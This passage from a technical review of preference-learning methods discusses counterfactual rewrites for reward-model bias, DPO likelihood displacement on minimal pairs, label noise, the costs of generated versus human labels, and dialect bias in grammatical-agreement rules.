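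In ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, the estimated effect of length depended heavily on whether answers were rewritten once or twice. Reber and colleagues print ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers. Across these, the average estimated effect of greater length is 0.019 points with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. The four answers that started out short gained an average of 0.025 points just from being lengthened and shortened again. Eight answers are too few for a precise estimate, but the two methods also gave substantially different results on the full dataset.

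The naive method overstated the length bias of FsfairX, a finished reward model. A successor designed to remove several of FsfairX's biases lost the remaining preference for length but began to penalise complexity, which a check for length alone would have missed.

### Whether both sides should be rewrites

Reber and colleagues tested scores, not training, so the implications for preference data are inferred. In CLAIR, the rewriter's habits appear only in the chosen responses. Pairing the first rewrite with the rewritten-back version would put those habits in both responses. Individual pairs would still differ in accidental ways, but under RATE's assumptions those differences don't favour either response on average.

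When both sides of a pair are rewrites, the pair contains only the rewriter's text, which may be far from what the model in training would write. Any damage from the first rewrite also carries over into the pair, so a preference pair made from the two replies about pills would be useless. Rewriting twice is inexpensive, though. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

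An option that needs fewer rewrites is to keep one original in each pair but vary the direction of the rewrite. In the worked example, the single-rewrite estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 average out to the correct 0.5. Similarly, the rewriter could improve weak answers in half of a dataset's pairs, making the rewrite the chosen response, and damage good answers in the other half, making the rewrite the rejected one. Like using the Bash comments in both directions, this would offset the rewriter's style, provided its habits are similar when it improves answers and when it damages them.

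A dataset builder who keeps the original text in every pair can still use a second rewrite, which changes the attribute back, to test the rewriter. If the rewriter changes only the attribute, the reward model should give the original and the rewritten-back version about the same score. Reber and colleagues credit Nikolaos Ignatiadis with suggesting double rewriting as a check. Comparing scores won't reveal changes that don't affect the reward model's score, but a model trained with DPO could still learn them. Training a simple classifier to tell originals from rewritten-back versions would catch more of these changes.

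### Training reward models on counterfactual pairs

Several later projects have trained reward models on pairs of this general kind. They call the pairs counterfactual because one text shows what the other would have been with a different attribute. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites an answer once to make it either better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy. Each rewrite is paired with its original, and the better of the two is the chosen response.

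They deal with accidental changes by adding ties. The same two answers appear under an unrelated question, so that two answers about vaccines might follow a question about cooking pasta, and the label says that neither is better. If $d$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(d) + \log\sigma(-d)\big],$$

which is lowest at $d=0$. Since neither answer is relevant any more, the reward model learns to give no credit for the polish of one of them.

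This raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B from 81.2% to 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. An earlier method that added about as much data reached 82.5%. On reWordBench, which applies changes such as paraphrases and typing errors to the same questions, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 72.7%. Every version with ties did better than one trained without them, which suggests that the rewrites alone left some unwanted cues in place. Srivastava and colleagues discuss using rewrites of rewrites as ties, but object that these might alter the meaning. They concede that their own rewrites don't isolate attributes perfectly either.

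Results elsewhere are less impressive. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five reward models on a mixture of ordinary preference data and pairs with one altered attribute. Accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard, a test in which style and correctness conflict, rose by only 2.0 points on average. One model gained 7.1 points and another lost 0.8. This fine-tuning was a baseline for their own method, so they had little reason to tune it carefully. Their method gained 8.3 points by adjusting only the last layer of the reward model. It learns separate internal directions for attributes such as length and confidence, plus one for whatever all the rewrites have in common, so that the rewriter's habits aren't confused with those attributes.

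*RewardExplainer* (2026) keeps the human-preferred response and rewrites the rejected one to add a superficial feature that the reward model scores too highly. Every rewrite is therefore on the rejected side, the reverse of CLAIR's imbalance. *DynaCF* (2026) makes its changes with rules to avoid the patterns a language model would introduce. It keeps only versions that stay close to the original and, in mathematics and code, only those with the numbers unchanged.

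*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applies RATE most directly. It uses double rewriting, so both texts in each pair are rewrites, to build 100 test pairs for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair. Across reward models and language models acting as judges, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The team then fine-tuned reward models on additional pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was always the rejected one. Conflicts fell to 32.5%, and overall accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same.

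Models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of the pairs, and reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15%, so the human majority evidently preferred the list in most pairs too. A rule that always marks the list as worse would therefore mislabel many of these pairs, and double rewriting can't fix that, however well it isolates the difference.

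## Why DPO can lower the probability of the preferred text

Training with DPO can make the preferred text less likely, even when the pair is correctly labeled and isolates exactly the right difference. This effect, called likelihood displacement, is possible because DPO rewards only a wider gap between the log-probabilities of the two texts, and the gap also widens when both fall but the rejected text's falls further.

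Take the sentences about dogs again, with $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose training moves "The dogs bark at night" from −20 to −25 and "The dogs barks at night" from −21 to −31. The margin is

$$0.1 \times \big[(-25 + 20) - (-31 + 21)\big] = 0.1 \times \big[-5 - (-10)\big] = 0.5,$$

and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474. That is a lower loss than the 0.513 of the first example, in which the good sentence gained probability. Here it has become $e^5$, or about 148, times less likely.

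The lost probability has to go to other texts. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the displacement benign if those texts are as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse. If probability moves from "The dogs bark at night" to "The dogs sleep at night", the model's grammar does not suffer. But probability can also move to nonsense. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that in a simplified model without word order, DPO shifts probability from the chosen text to texts made up only of the words that most distinguish the chosen text from the rejected one. In the example above, such a text would be "bark bark bark bark bark".

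### Two texts that move together

Minimal pairs raise the question because an update that changes one sentence will usually change its near-copy too. Yuan and colleagues put this into a formula. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which the weights would have to move to raise each text. After one small DPO step, with $C$ a positive number that depends on the step size,

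$$\text{change in } \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \text{change in } \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is large when raising the log-probability of one text also raises that of the other. Suppose $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 5$. The log-probability of the chosen text then changes by $-C$ and that of the rejected text by $-4C$, so both fall while the gap between them grows. If the product were 1, the log-probability of the chosen text would rise by $3C$.

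However similar the two gradients are, the probability of the chosen text can fall in this approximation only if the rejected text has the longer gradient. Otherwise, their inner product can't exceed $\|g_w\|^2$. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected text often had the longer gradient. The same is probably true of grammar pairs, because improbable words tend to produce longer gradients.

### The words after the error

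Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, observed this fall in probability in datasets whose paired texts were only a few edits apart. They attribute it to the words after the difference, such as "at night". The words before the verb are the same in both sentences, so their effects cancel. At the verb, training favours "bark" over "barks", as intended. But "at night" follows both verbs, so training makes it more likely after "bark" and less likely after "barks".

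The upward and downward pushes on a shared word don't balance. Pal and colleagues assume that the word is at least as probable after the correct form as after the wrong one, which seems reasonable for grammar. Suppose "night" has a probability of 0.6 after "The dogs bark at" and 0.5 after "The dogs barks at". Each push is proportional to 1 minus the word's probability, so the upward push is 0.4 and the downward push is 0.5. If the same weights control both predictions, the net push is −0.1, and "night" becomes less likely in both sentences.

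The effect is small at first. If "night" has only one competitor, Yuan and colleagues' version of the argument predicts that the log-probability of "night" falls by 0.08, in units where the verb's rises by about 1. A dozen such words would cancel the verb's gain. As the probability of "bark" approaches 1, however, its log-probability has less room to rise, while those of the shared words can keep falling.

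Yuan and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-2 with pairs that really were minimal and made for training, although they concerned sentiment and not grammar. The prompt was a tweet, such as "1 week to my Birthday!", and the two responses gave the right and the wrong sentiment. They compared different endings:

| Chosen / rejected | Probability of the chosen response |
|---|---|
| Positive. / Negative. | rose |
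| Positive / Negative sentiment. | fell |
| Positive / Negative sentiment based on my judgement. | fell further |

In a fourth version, with shared words on both sides of the difference, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words were far more alike. This is the best evidence for the argument on minimal pairs, but it doesn't explain all the results. By the gradient formula, the probability of the chosen response should have risen in all three rows. Yuan and colleagues suspect that it didn't because the one-step approximation is too loose.

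### A penalty for falling below the start

Pal and colleagues' remedy is a penalty that applies only when the chosen text is less likely than it was before training. In Yuan and colleagues' notation, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)] - \lambda \max\big(0, -\Delta(y_w)\big)\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, $\Delta(y_w) = -5$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty is 1, the margin drops from 0.5 to −0.5, and the loss becomes 0.974. Letting both sentences fall is now worse than not training at all.

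The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the training of a Polish language model, summarises the experiments on this loss as showing that it outperformed plain DPO, particularly when the paired texts differed by only a few edits. Yuan and colleagues also trained with it on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with better and worse summaries. It made the chosen summaries more likely, whereas plain DPO made both the chosen and the rejected summaries less likely.

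The penalty can also raise the probability of the rejected text. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, raising a chosen text whose probability has fallen below its starting value counts three times as much as lowering the rejected one. In the gradient example above, the chosen text would then rise by $7C$ and the rejected one by $6C$. Yuan and colleagues note more generally that anything that raises the chosen text's probability makes it harder to lower the rejected text's.

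The penalty has another side effect for minimal pairs. It depends only on the chosen text, so when it is active, the shared words "The dogs" no longer cancel out, and it matters again whether they belong to the prompt or the response. Training can also avoid the penalty by raising the probability of "The dogs" while the probability of "at night" keeps falling.

### Similar vectors instead of similar wording

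Razin and colleagues show that displacement can occur even when the preferred and rejected texts share no words. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

Their explanation starts from how a model predicts the next word. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden vector. It then scores each possible next word by multiplying the hidden vector with a vector stored for that word. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the stored vector for "No" minus the one for "Never".

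In an invented example, each word has two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2, 3) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (0, −2), so the negation they share cancels out of the update. Moving the hidden vector by that amount lowers the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 6, and leaves that of "Yes" unchanged. If the model started at 85% "No", 14% "Yes" and 1% "Never", it ends at about 45% "No" and 55% "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, as DPO requires, but the model now mostly gives the opposite answer.

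The same reasoning is less worrying for subject-verb agreement. Subtracting "barks" from "bark" should leave something like the difference between plural and singular, so other plural verbs, such as "sleep", would gain probability. "Bark" might lose probability to them after "The dogs", but that would be harmless and close to what a grammar trainer wants. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

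For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let $a$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen text, and $b$ the same sum for the rejected text. Then

$$\text{CHES} = a \cdot b - \|a\|^2.$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two texts more similarly. If $a = (3, 1)$, a rejected text with $b = (3, 2)$ scores $11 - 10 = 1$, and one with $b = (-1, 3)$ scores $0 - 10 = -10$.

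They tested the score by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback, taking 512 pairs at each of five points from the lowest scores to the highest, and training models on each group separately. The probability of the chosen responses rose in the group with the lowest CHES scores, and it fell further with each step up in score. Ranking the pairs by edit distance did not predict these drops, since the probability of the chosen responses rose in almost every group, including those with the most similar wording.

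This result is weaker evidence about minimal pairs than it looks. UltraFeedback's answers come from different models, so even similar ones rarely differ by a single controlled word. Some are identical. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes an UltraFeedback pair in which both answers are "Female." The gradients of identical answers cancel, so DPO learns nothing from such a pair. If the group with the smallest edit distances contained many of these pairs, it would show little displacement for a reason that doesn't apply to minimal pairs such as "bark" and "barks". The CHES score also reflects length. Almost all hidden vectors have positive inner products with each other, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score. The two texts in a minimal pair are roughly equal in length, which removes this part of the score's predictive power.

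### When refusals compete with refusals

In their other main experiment, which shows what catastrophic displacement can do, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses per request, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliance. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of them, and a reward model ranked those pairs.

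After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on new prompts. Some of the probability lost by the preferred refusals went to compliant responses, much as training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely. The on-policy pairs were only loosely matched, but the model treated the two responses in each pair as nearly the same, which is what matters here.

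Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, reversed the effect and raised refusal rates. This filtering worked better than keeping all the pairs and adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss. When more than 15% of the pairs were kept, refusal rates dropped again. Razin and colleagues conclude that preference data should contain "sufficiently distinct preferences". Taken literally, this advice would rule out minimal pairs, and it conflicts with Huang and Goyal's hypothesis that the best pairs differ little except in quality. But we can't infer from a refusal experiment what happens with grammar, where the probability may move to safer outputs. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following.

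### An experiment to separate the two accounts

Both accounts attribute the fall in the preferred text's probability to overlap between the updates for the preferred and rejected texts, but they differ on which measure of similarity predicts it. Edit distance can't rank pairs that differ by one word, because it is the same for all of them. The number of words the two texts share after the difference can vary, however, and the accounts make different predictions when it does.

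Pal and colleagues' argument implies that a longer shared ending does more harm, but by the CHES score, it should do less. The score uses only the vectors that precede each token, so if two sentences differ only in their last token, all those vectors are identical and the score is exactly zero. Words after the difference make the vectors diverge. If the sums of the two sentences' vectors stay about equal in length, the score can then only drop below zero, which should mean less displacement.

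The sentiment pairs favour Pal and colleagues' explanation, since longer endings lowered the probability of the chosen response more. But this could also be because a longer response has more words that can lose probability. Razin and colleagues derived the CHES score by simplifying a formula that gives each product of two vectors its own weight. They set all the weights to one because most are positive in ordinary preference data, but the exact weights could matter more for near-identical texts.

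A better test would train on "The dogs bark", "The dogs bark at night" and "The dogs bark at night when the neighbours come home", each paired with its "barks" version, and record the probability of every word. If only the words after the verb became less probable, the cause would be the shared ending. If "bark" itself became less probable in the shortest sentence, the cause would have to be the word vectors. The experiment should also record which other sentences become more probable. Displacement could be one reason why DPO on corrupted sentences made SAGA's Icelandic model parse less often, but checking this would require similar measurements.

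### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

A search found no tests of the newer remedies on grammatical minimal pairs, so the best way to predict their effects on such pairs is to examine their formulas.

Several methods change the loss. DPO-Shift multiplies $\Delta(y_l)$ by a number $f$ slightly below 1, which reduces the reward for making the rejected text less likely. In the example, $f = 0.9$ reduces the margin from 0.5 to 0.4. Yang and colleagues show that this helps the chosen text whenever the two gradients have a positive product, as they did for 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs, but that it usually makes the margin smaller. They trained on UltraFeedback and a second set of ordinary preference pairs. On a minimal pair, the shared opening would no longer cancel completely, so the method would act partly as ordinary training on "The dogs".

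Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, replace the constant $\beta$ with one that grows as a text loses probability. If the log probability of the chosen text falls by 1 and that of the rejected text by 2, the margin is 0.1 under DPO but about 1.2 under their loss. Their loss therefore flattens out before either text has lost much probability. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four passes. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass, compared with 4.21% under the new loss. After four passes, the DPO model's summaries beat the starting model's 34.7% of the time. The new loss reached 51.0%, about even with the starting model.

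Other losses more directly keep the chosen text's probability from falling, as anchored preference optimization does in some settings. *ACPO* (2026), for models that handle images and text, keeps the chosen response's reward steady, so that training mainly changes the rejected one's. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that keeps the pair's total probability constant, so that the chosen text gains what the rejected one loses. That would work well for "bark" and "barks" if the aim is to protect the chosen sentence, but it would also limit a harmless shift in probability towards "The dogs sleep".

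The other approach is to change the data. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one DPO step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, as intended. When they took a step on many pairs at once, the probability of many chosen responses fell. They attribute this partly to related meanings across pairs, which is a concern for a template generator that reuses a small vocabulary thousands of times. Their remedy is to sample better responses from the model over several rounds as it improves. After two rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, the model beat one trained on the original pairs 58.6% of the time. This is a gain in quality, but not direct evidence of less displacement.

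*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the pairs that are hard for DPO but uses them for ordinary fine-tuning. On UltraFeedback, this worked better than removing pairs with high CHES scores. It would defeat the purpose of agreement pairs, though, because fine-tuning on "The dogs bark" makes no use of the ungrammatical sentence paired with it.

A simpler option for minimal pairs is to leave out the shared ending. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) sketches a DPO loss of this kind for corrections to a model's reasoning. The prompt contains everything up to the mistake, and the two responses are only the original passage and its replacement. The paper leaves to future work a comparison with its own method, which trains on the replacements alone. Yuan and colleagues similarly propose a loss that learns which tokens to compare, but a program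 that generates minimal pairs can record which tokens it changed, so they don't need to be learned.

In the dogs example, the word vectors could still cause displacement, but not of "at night". The shared endings may explain why Noji and Takamura's sentence-level margin raised perplexity much more than their word-level margin, since only the sentence-level margin acts on the words after the verb.

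## Generated pairs compared with human preference labels

The program that generates a minimal pair also labels one side as better, and people who check the pair help show whether that label is right. In ordinary preference data, people compare two unconstrained responses to the same prompt, and their choice becomes the label. The agreement rate from checking therefore estimates how accurate the program's labels are, while the agreement rate from ordinary labelling measures how often people share a preference and can be low even if nobody made a mistake.

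### Checking pairs about meaning

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) uses about 43,000 English minimal pairs to test whether a model understands what a sentence pattern means. GPT-5 filled in templates to produce sentences such as "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt." A program then added a statement in two versions, one right ("The one who provided the receipt is Gianna") and one wrong ("The one who provided the receipt is Nancy").

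To check the labels, 168 native speakers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each chose the more plausible continuation for 16 items. This gave three judgements for each of 896 items. The majority picked the intended continuation for 96.65% of the items, close to the 96.4% in BLiMP's check. All three raters agreed on 83.59% of the items.

Agreement was well below these averages for the conative construction, which puts "at" before the object, as in "She kicked at the ball". According to the theory, this construction leaves open whether the kick landed, so the intended continuation is "Whether she succeeded in kicking the ball is unclear", and the wrong one has "clear". Half of these items instead use the plain "kicked the ball", for which "clear" is right. A majority of the three raters agreed with the label on only 67.86% of the items, and all three agreed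 with each other on 44.64%. Guessing would give 50% and 25%. The construction accounted for 56 of the 896 items but 18 of the 30 on which the majority contradicted the label.

Oba and Sugawara comment that judgements of these items may vary more. Many speakers may also simply picture the ball moving, in which case the labels follow a theory that ordinary readers don't share. An earlier filter, which used a language model to check that each sentence fitted its statement, didn't catch the problem.

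### Choosing between ordinary answers

People agree much less when they compare free-form answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual judgements behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both answers in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. Excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

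Most of this disagreement was a matter of taste. Zhang and colleagues classified disputed pairs by hand and found that answer length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers contributed in 14% and 24%, respectively.

Published agreement figures also depend on which judgements the builders keep. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after measures that included keeping only the three annotators who agreed most. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a successor dataset of 40,476 comparisons, reports 0.890.

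Other projects report plain percentages. For *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, people and language models judged the same 300 pairs of answers. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues had two team members judge 50 pairs for each of two tasks, and compared their choices with those of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They also cite the figure for Anthropic's helpfulness data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their own comparisons after three days.

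| Who agreed with whom | Material | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two CxMP raters | 896 generated pairs | 89 |
| Two CxMP raters | 56 conative pairs | 63 |
| Two people | Anthropic's helpfulness data | 63 |
| Two people, *TaP* | 300 pairs of answers | about 80 |
| Two people, Banerjee and colleagues | 50 chat answers / 50 summaries | 80 / 60 |
| One person after three days | 75 comparisons | 68 |
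| A person and a language model, *TaP* | 300 pairs of answers | up to 90 |
| A person and a language model, Banerjee and colleagues | 50 chat answers / 50 summaries | 72–76 / 66–78 |

The CxMP figures in the table are converted to agreement between pairs of raters. All three raters agreed on 83.59% of items. On the remaining 16.41%, only two agreed, which counts as one of three possible pairs, so the overall rate is 83.59% plus a third of 16.41%, or 89.06%. The studies used different scales, and samples of 50 are small, so differences of a few points mean little.

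Two raters agreed on the conative pairs about as often as two people did on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where agreement was 63%. That rate is unsurprising for helpfulness, because people want different things from an answer. But the generator labels one continuation in each conative pair as right, so a similar rate there casts doubt on the labels.

Language models agreed with people roughly as often as people agreed with each other. In *TaP*, models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, and the model that labelled training data for Banerjee and colleagues matched its own majority vote in about 90% of repeated judgements. This consistency doesn't show that the judgements were accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's. *Adapting LLM Judges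 to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) notes that even the best judges differ systematically from people. The Bash judge's 96% agreement with experts belongs with the checks of generated pairs, because that judge had to decide whether a finished pair was sound.

### What randomly reversed labels do

Suppose a dataset has many pairs of the same kind, such as plural subjects with "bark" and "barks", and a share $e$ of them has its labels reversed at random. If the model can't tell the reversed pairs from the others, it has to settle on one margin $m$ for all of them. The average DPO loss is then

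$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m).$$

It is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 1-e$, which gives

$$m^* = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

With 4% of the labels reversed, the best margin is 3.18. At that margin, the 96 correct pairs in every hundred each push it up with a strength of 0.04, and the 4 reversed pairs each push it down with a strength of 0.96. The upward and downward pushes each total 3.84, so the margin stays where it is.

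*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a general version of this result for Bradley-Terry training. If some set of scores can express how often each response beats the other in the data, counting mistaken labels, the trained model reproduces those rates.

| Labels reversed | Two such raters agree | Best margin | Lowest average loss |
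|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 92% | 3.18 | 0.168 |
| 11% | 80% | 2.09 | 0.347 |
| 28% | 60% | 0.94 | 0.593 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.693 |

The second column is calculated by assuming that each rater independently picks the wrong side with probability $e$, so two raters agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. A reversal rate of 4% is close to the share of labels that most raters contradicted in BLiMP and CxMP. A reversal rate of 28% would produce the 60% agreement between the two people who judged summaries for Banerjee and colleagues. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap between the two log-probabilities would grow by 31.8 at a reversal rate of 4%, but only by 9.4 at 28%.

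Training would converge to these margins if it ran long enough, but DPO usually stops earlier. A large model can also memorise individual reversed pairs instead of averaging over them.

Disagreement in human data can also reflect real differences in preference rather than reversed labels. If 72% of people prefer a short answer and 28% a long one, the correct margin is 0.94. Ordinary training doesn't reliably learn this margin. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the two datasets and found that the models predicted about as strong a preference for disputed pairs as for undisputed ones, even when every annotator's label was included in training.

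More data makes up for random reversals. At a reversal rate of 28%, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is 14% with five pairs and practically zero with 101. With enough pairs, the model learns the right preference, but less strongly than it would without reversals.

### Errors that more data doesn't remove

An off-target change that always points the same way is worse. Suppose the chosen text is shorter in 90% of a dataset's pairs. A model that always picks the shorter text, regardless of grammar, will be right 90% of the time, and the best margin for that rule alone is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The share of pairs with a shorter chosen text would typically vary around 90% by about three points with 100 pairs and by 0.3 points with 10,000. Generating more pairs only makes the evidence for the length rule more precise, but balancing them so that the chosen text is shorter in half would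 reduce the rule's margin to $\ln 1 = 0$.

Reversed labels can also cluster in one kind of sentence. Judged by the majority of CxMP's raters, the label is wrong for 3.35% of all items. If those errors were spread evenly, the best margin would be 3.36 everywhere. But the error rate is 32% for conative sentences, which a model can easily recognise, so the best margin for them is only 0.75. For the other constructions, the error rate is 1.4% and the best margin is 4.23.

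Human labels contain systematic errors too. If most raters are too easily impressed by long answers, hiring more of them won't help. Adding more language models to a panel of judges doesn't help much either, because their mistakes overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine of them are worth about two independent judges. If a generator produces biased pairs, its builder can correct the rule and regenerate the whole dataset, whereas replacing biased human labels takes new human work.

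### Prices and equal budgets

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference label costs about $1.30, based on what crowdworkers earned for an earlier dataset. Their synthetic pairs, in which one language model wrote both answers and another chose between them, cost about 1 cent each for chat and 2 cents for summaries. Judging, a step that a template generator skips, accounted for 98.5% of the cost of the chat pairs because the judge model produced 32 verdicts on each one.

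The main expenses of generating pairs automatically are writing the rules and checking the output. CxMP's raters received £1.50 each, or £252 in total before the platform's fees, which comes to 28 pence per item for three judgements. They checked about 2% of the dataset's 43,000 pairs. Having people judge every pair at the same rate would cost about £12,000.

A search found no experiment that trained on generated minimal pairs and on human preference labels with equal budgets. The study by Banerjee and colleagues comes closest, although its pairs are all ordinary free-form answers, not minimal pairs. They trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on human or synthetic data, first by fine-tuning on the chosen answers and then with DPO. They tested budgets of $100 to $1,000 for each source, and also $13,000 for human data. $1,000 bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000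 synthetic chat pairs. They used gpt-oss-20b to compare each model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts.

The synthetic data matched or beat the human data at every budget where both were tested. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which scores levelled off or fell. For chat, the best human dataset exceeded the highest synthetic score in two of the three models, but only at $13,000. For summaries, human data never reached the highest synthetic score. In one case, a small amount of human data lowered the win rate. Summaries by Qwen-2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, won 41% of comparisons before training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and 52% after 10,000.

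When a $13,000 budget was split between human and synthetic data, Llama-3.1-8B's summaries won 52% to 56% of comparisons. They won 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone at its best-performing budget.

This is good evidence about what a given sum buys, but not about the labels themselves, because the answers in the human and synthetic datasets came from different sources. The dataset with better answers could therefore have had an advantage in the fine-tuning stage. A language model also did the final scoring, and its preferences may partly overlap with those of the model that labelled the synthetic data. Having people and a language model judge the same answers would isolate the effect of the labels.

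The human datasets also differed a great deal from one another. One, SHP, infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and all three chat models performed worse after training on it than before. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that votes reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness.

An equal-budget experiment on minimal pairs would need to measure both grammar and general helpfulness, because a grammar test alone would favour agreement pairs and a chat benchmark alone would favour human comparisons of chat answers.

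### Differences a rule can and cannot state

Generated pairs suit contrasts that somebody can write down in advance, such as the form of a verb or the effect of `-v`. They are of little use for the question "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?", an example from Zhang and colleagues in which one answer has 356 words and the other 53. Some people want the list of considerations and others want a quick reply. A rule could favour either answer, but it couldn't determine which one the user would prefer. Helpfulness, tone and the balance between caution and completeness require someone's judgement.

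The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common biases in human judgement: longer answers look more helpful, and people may prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. Instructions may reduce these biases. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) had guidance to focus on substance, and only 5.9% of their written reasons mentioned style, though people don't always know what swayed them. A generator can avoid length bias by making both answers in a minimal pair the same length.

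People are also less consistent than a program, which applies the same rule every time, though this is an advantage only if the rule is right. The ten participants who repeated their comparisons after three days preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that typical annotators in two other datasets also gave inconsistent scores to similar prompts.

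Even well-supported linguistic theories don't always supply the right rule. According to the theory of uniform information density, speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence, without jumps in how surprising the words are. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to turn this into a training reward. Their pilot experiments rewarded evenness both from word to word and across the whole answer, but the reward ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one only slightly more often than chance.

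They then reversed half of the assumption. The new reward still favoured smooth changes from word to word, but now favoured more variation across the whole answer, since a long text may move from an easy greeting to a dense explanation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a win rate of 45.8% on AlpacaEval. Training with the original direction for the whole answer lowered it to 21.0%, and training with the reversed direction raised it to 63.2%. For a Mistral model, both directions raised the win rate, from 19.2% to 31.3% and 34.3%. Overall, the new method did about as well as SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

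Li and Xu could notice the problem because they had existing preference pairs labelled by a reward model. If they had instead generated pairs from the theory, always marking the more even text as chosen, the labels would have matched the theory perfectly, and only an outside check could have exposed the mistake.

### Whose grammar the rule enforces

A generator's rule may also be right for some speakers and wrong for others. In parts of northern England and Scotland, present-tense verbs traditionally take -s after a plural noun but not right after "they", so speakers say "the birds sings" but "they sing". "The dogs barks", the standard example of an error in this field, is therefore grammatical for some of these speakers.

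Agreement rules would reject many other regular forms. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) lists "He eat" as a present-tense form in African American English. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (2020) gives "The folks was there" for the same variety and "He want to see how we talk" for Colloquial Singapore English. A program that generates agreement pairs would mark such forms as worse every time. Training on those pairs could make a model less likely to write these forms, even for a user who writes them, and perhaps worse at handling text that contains them.

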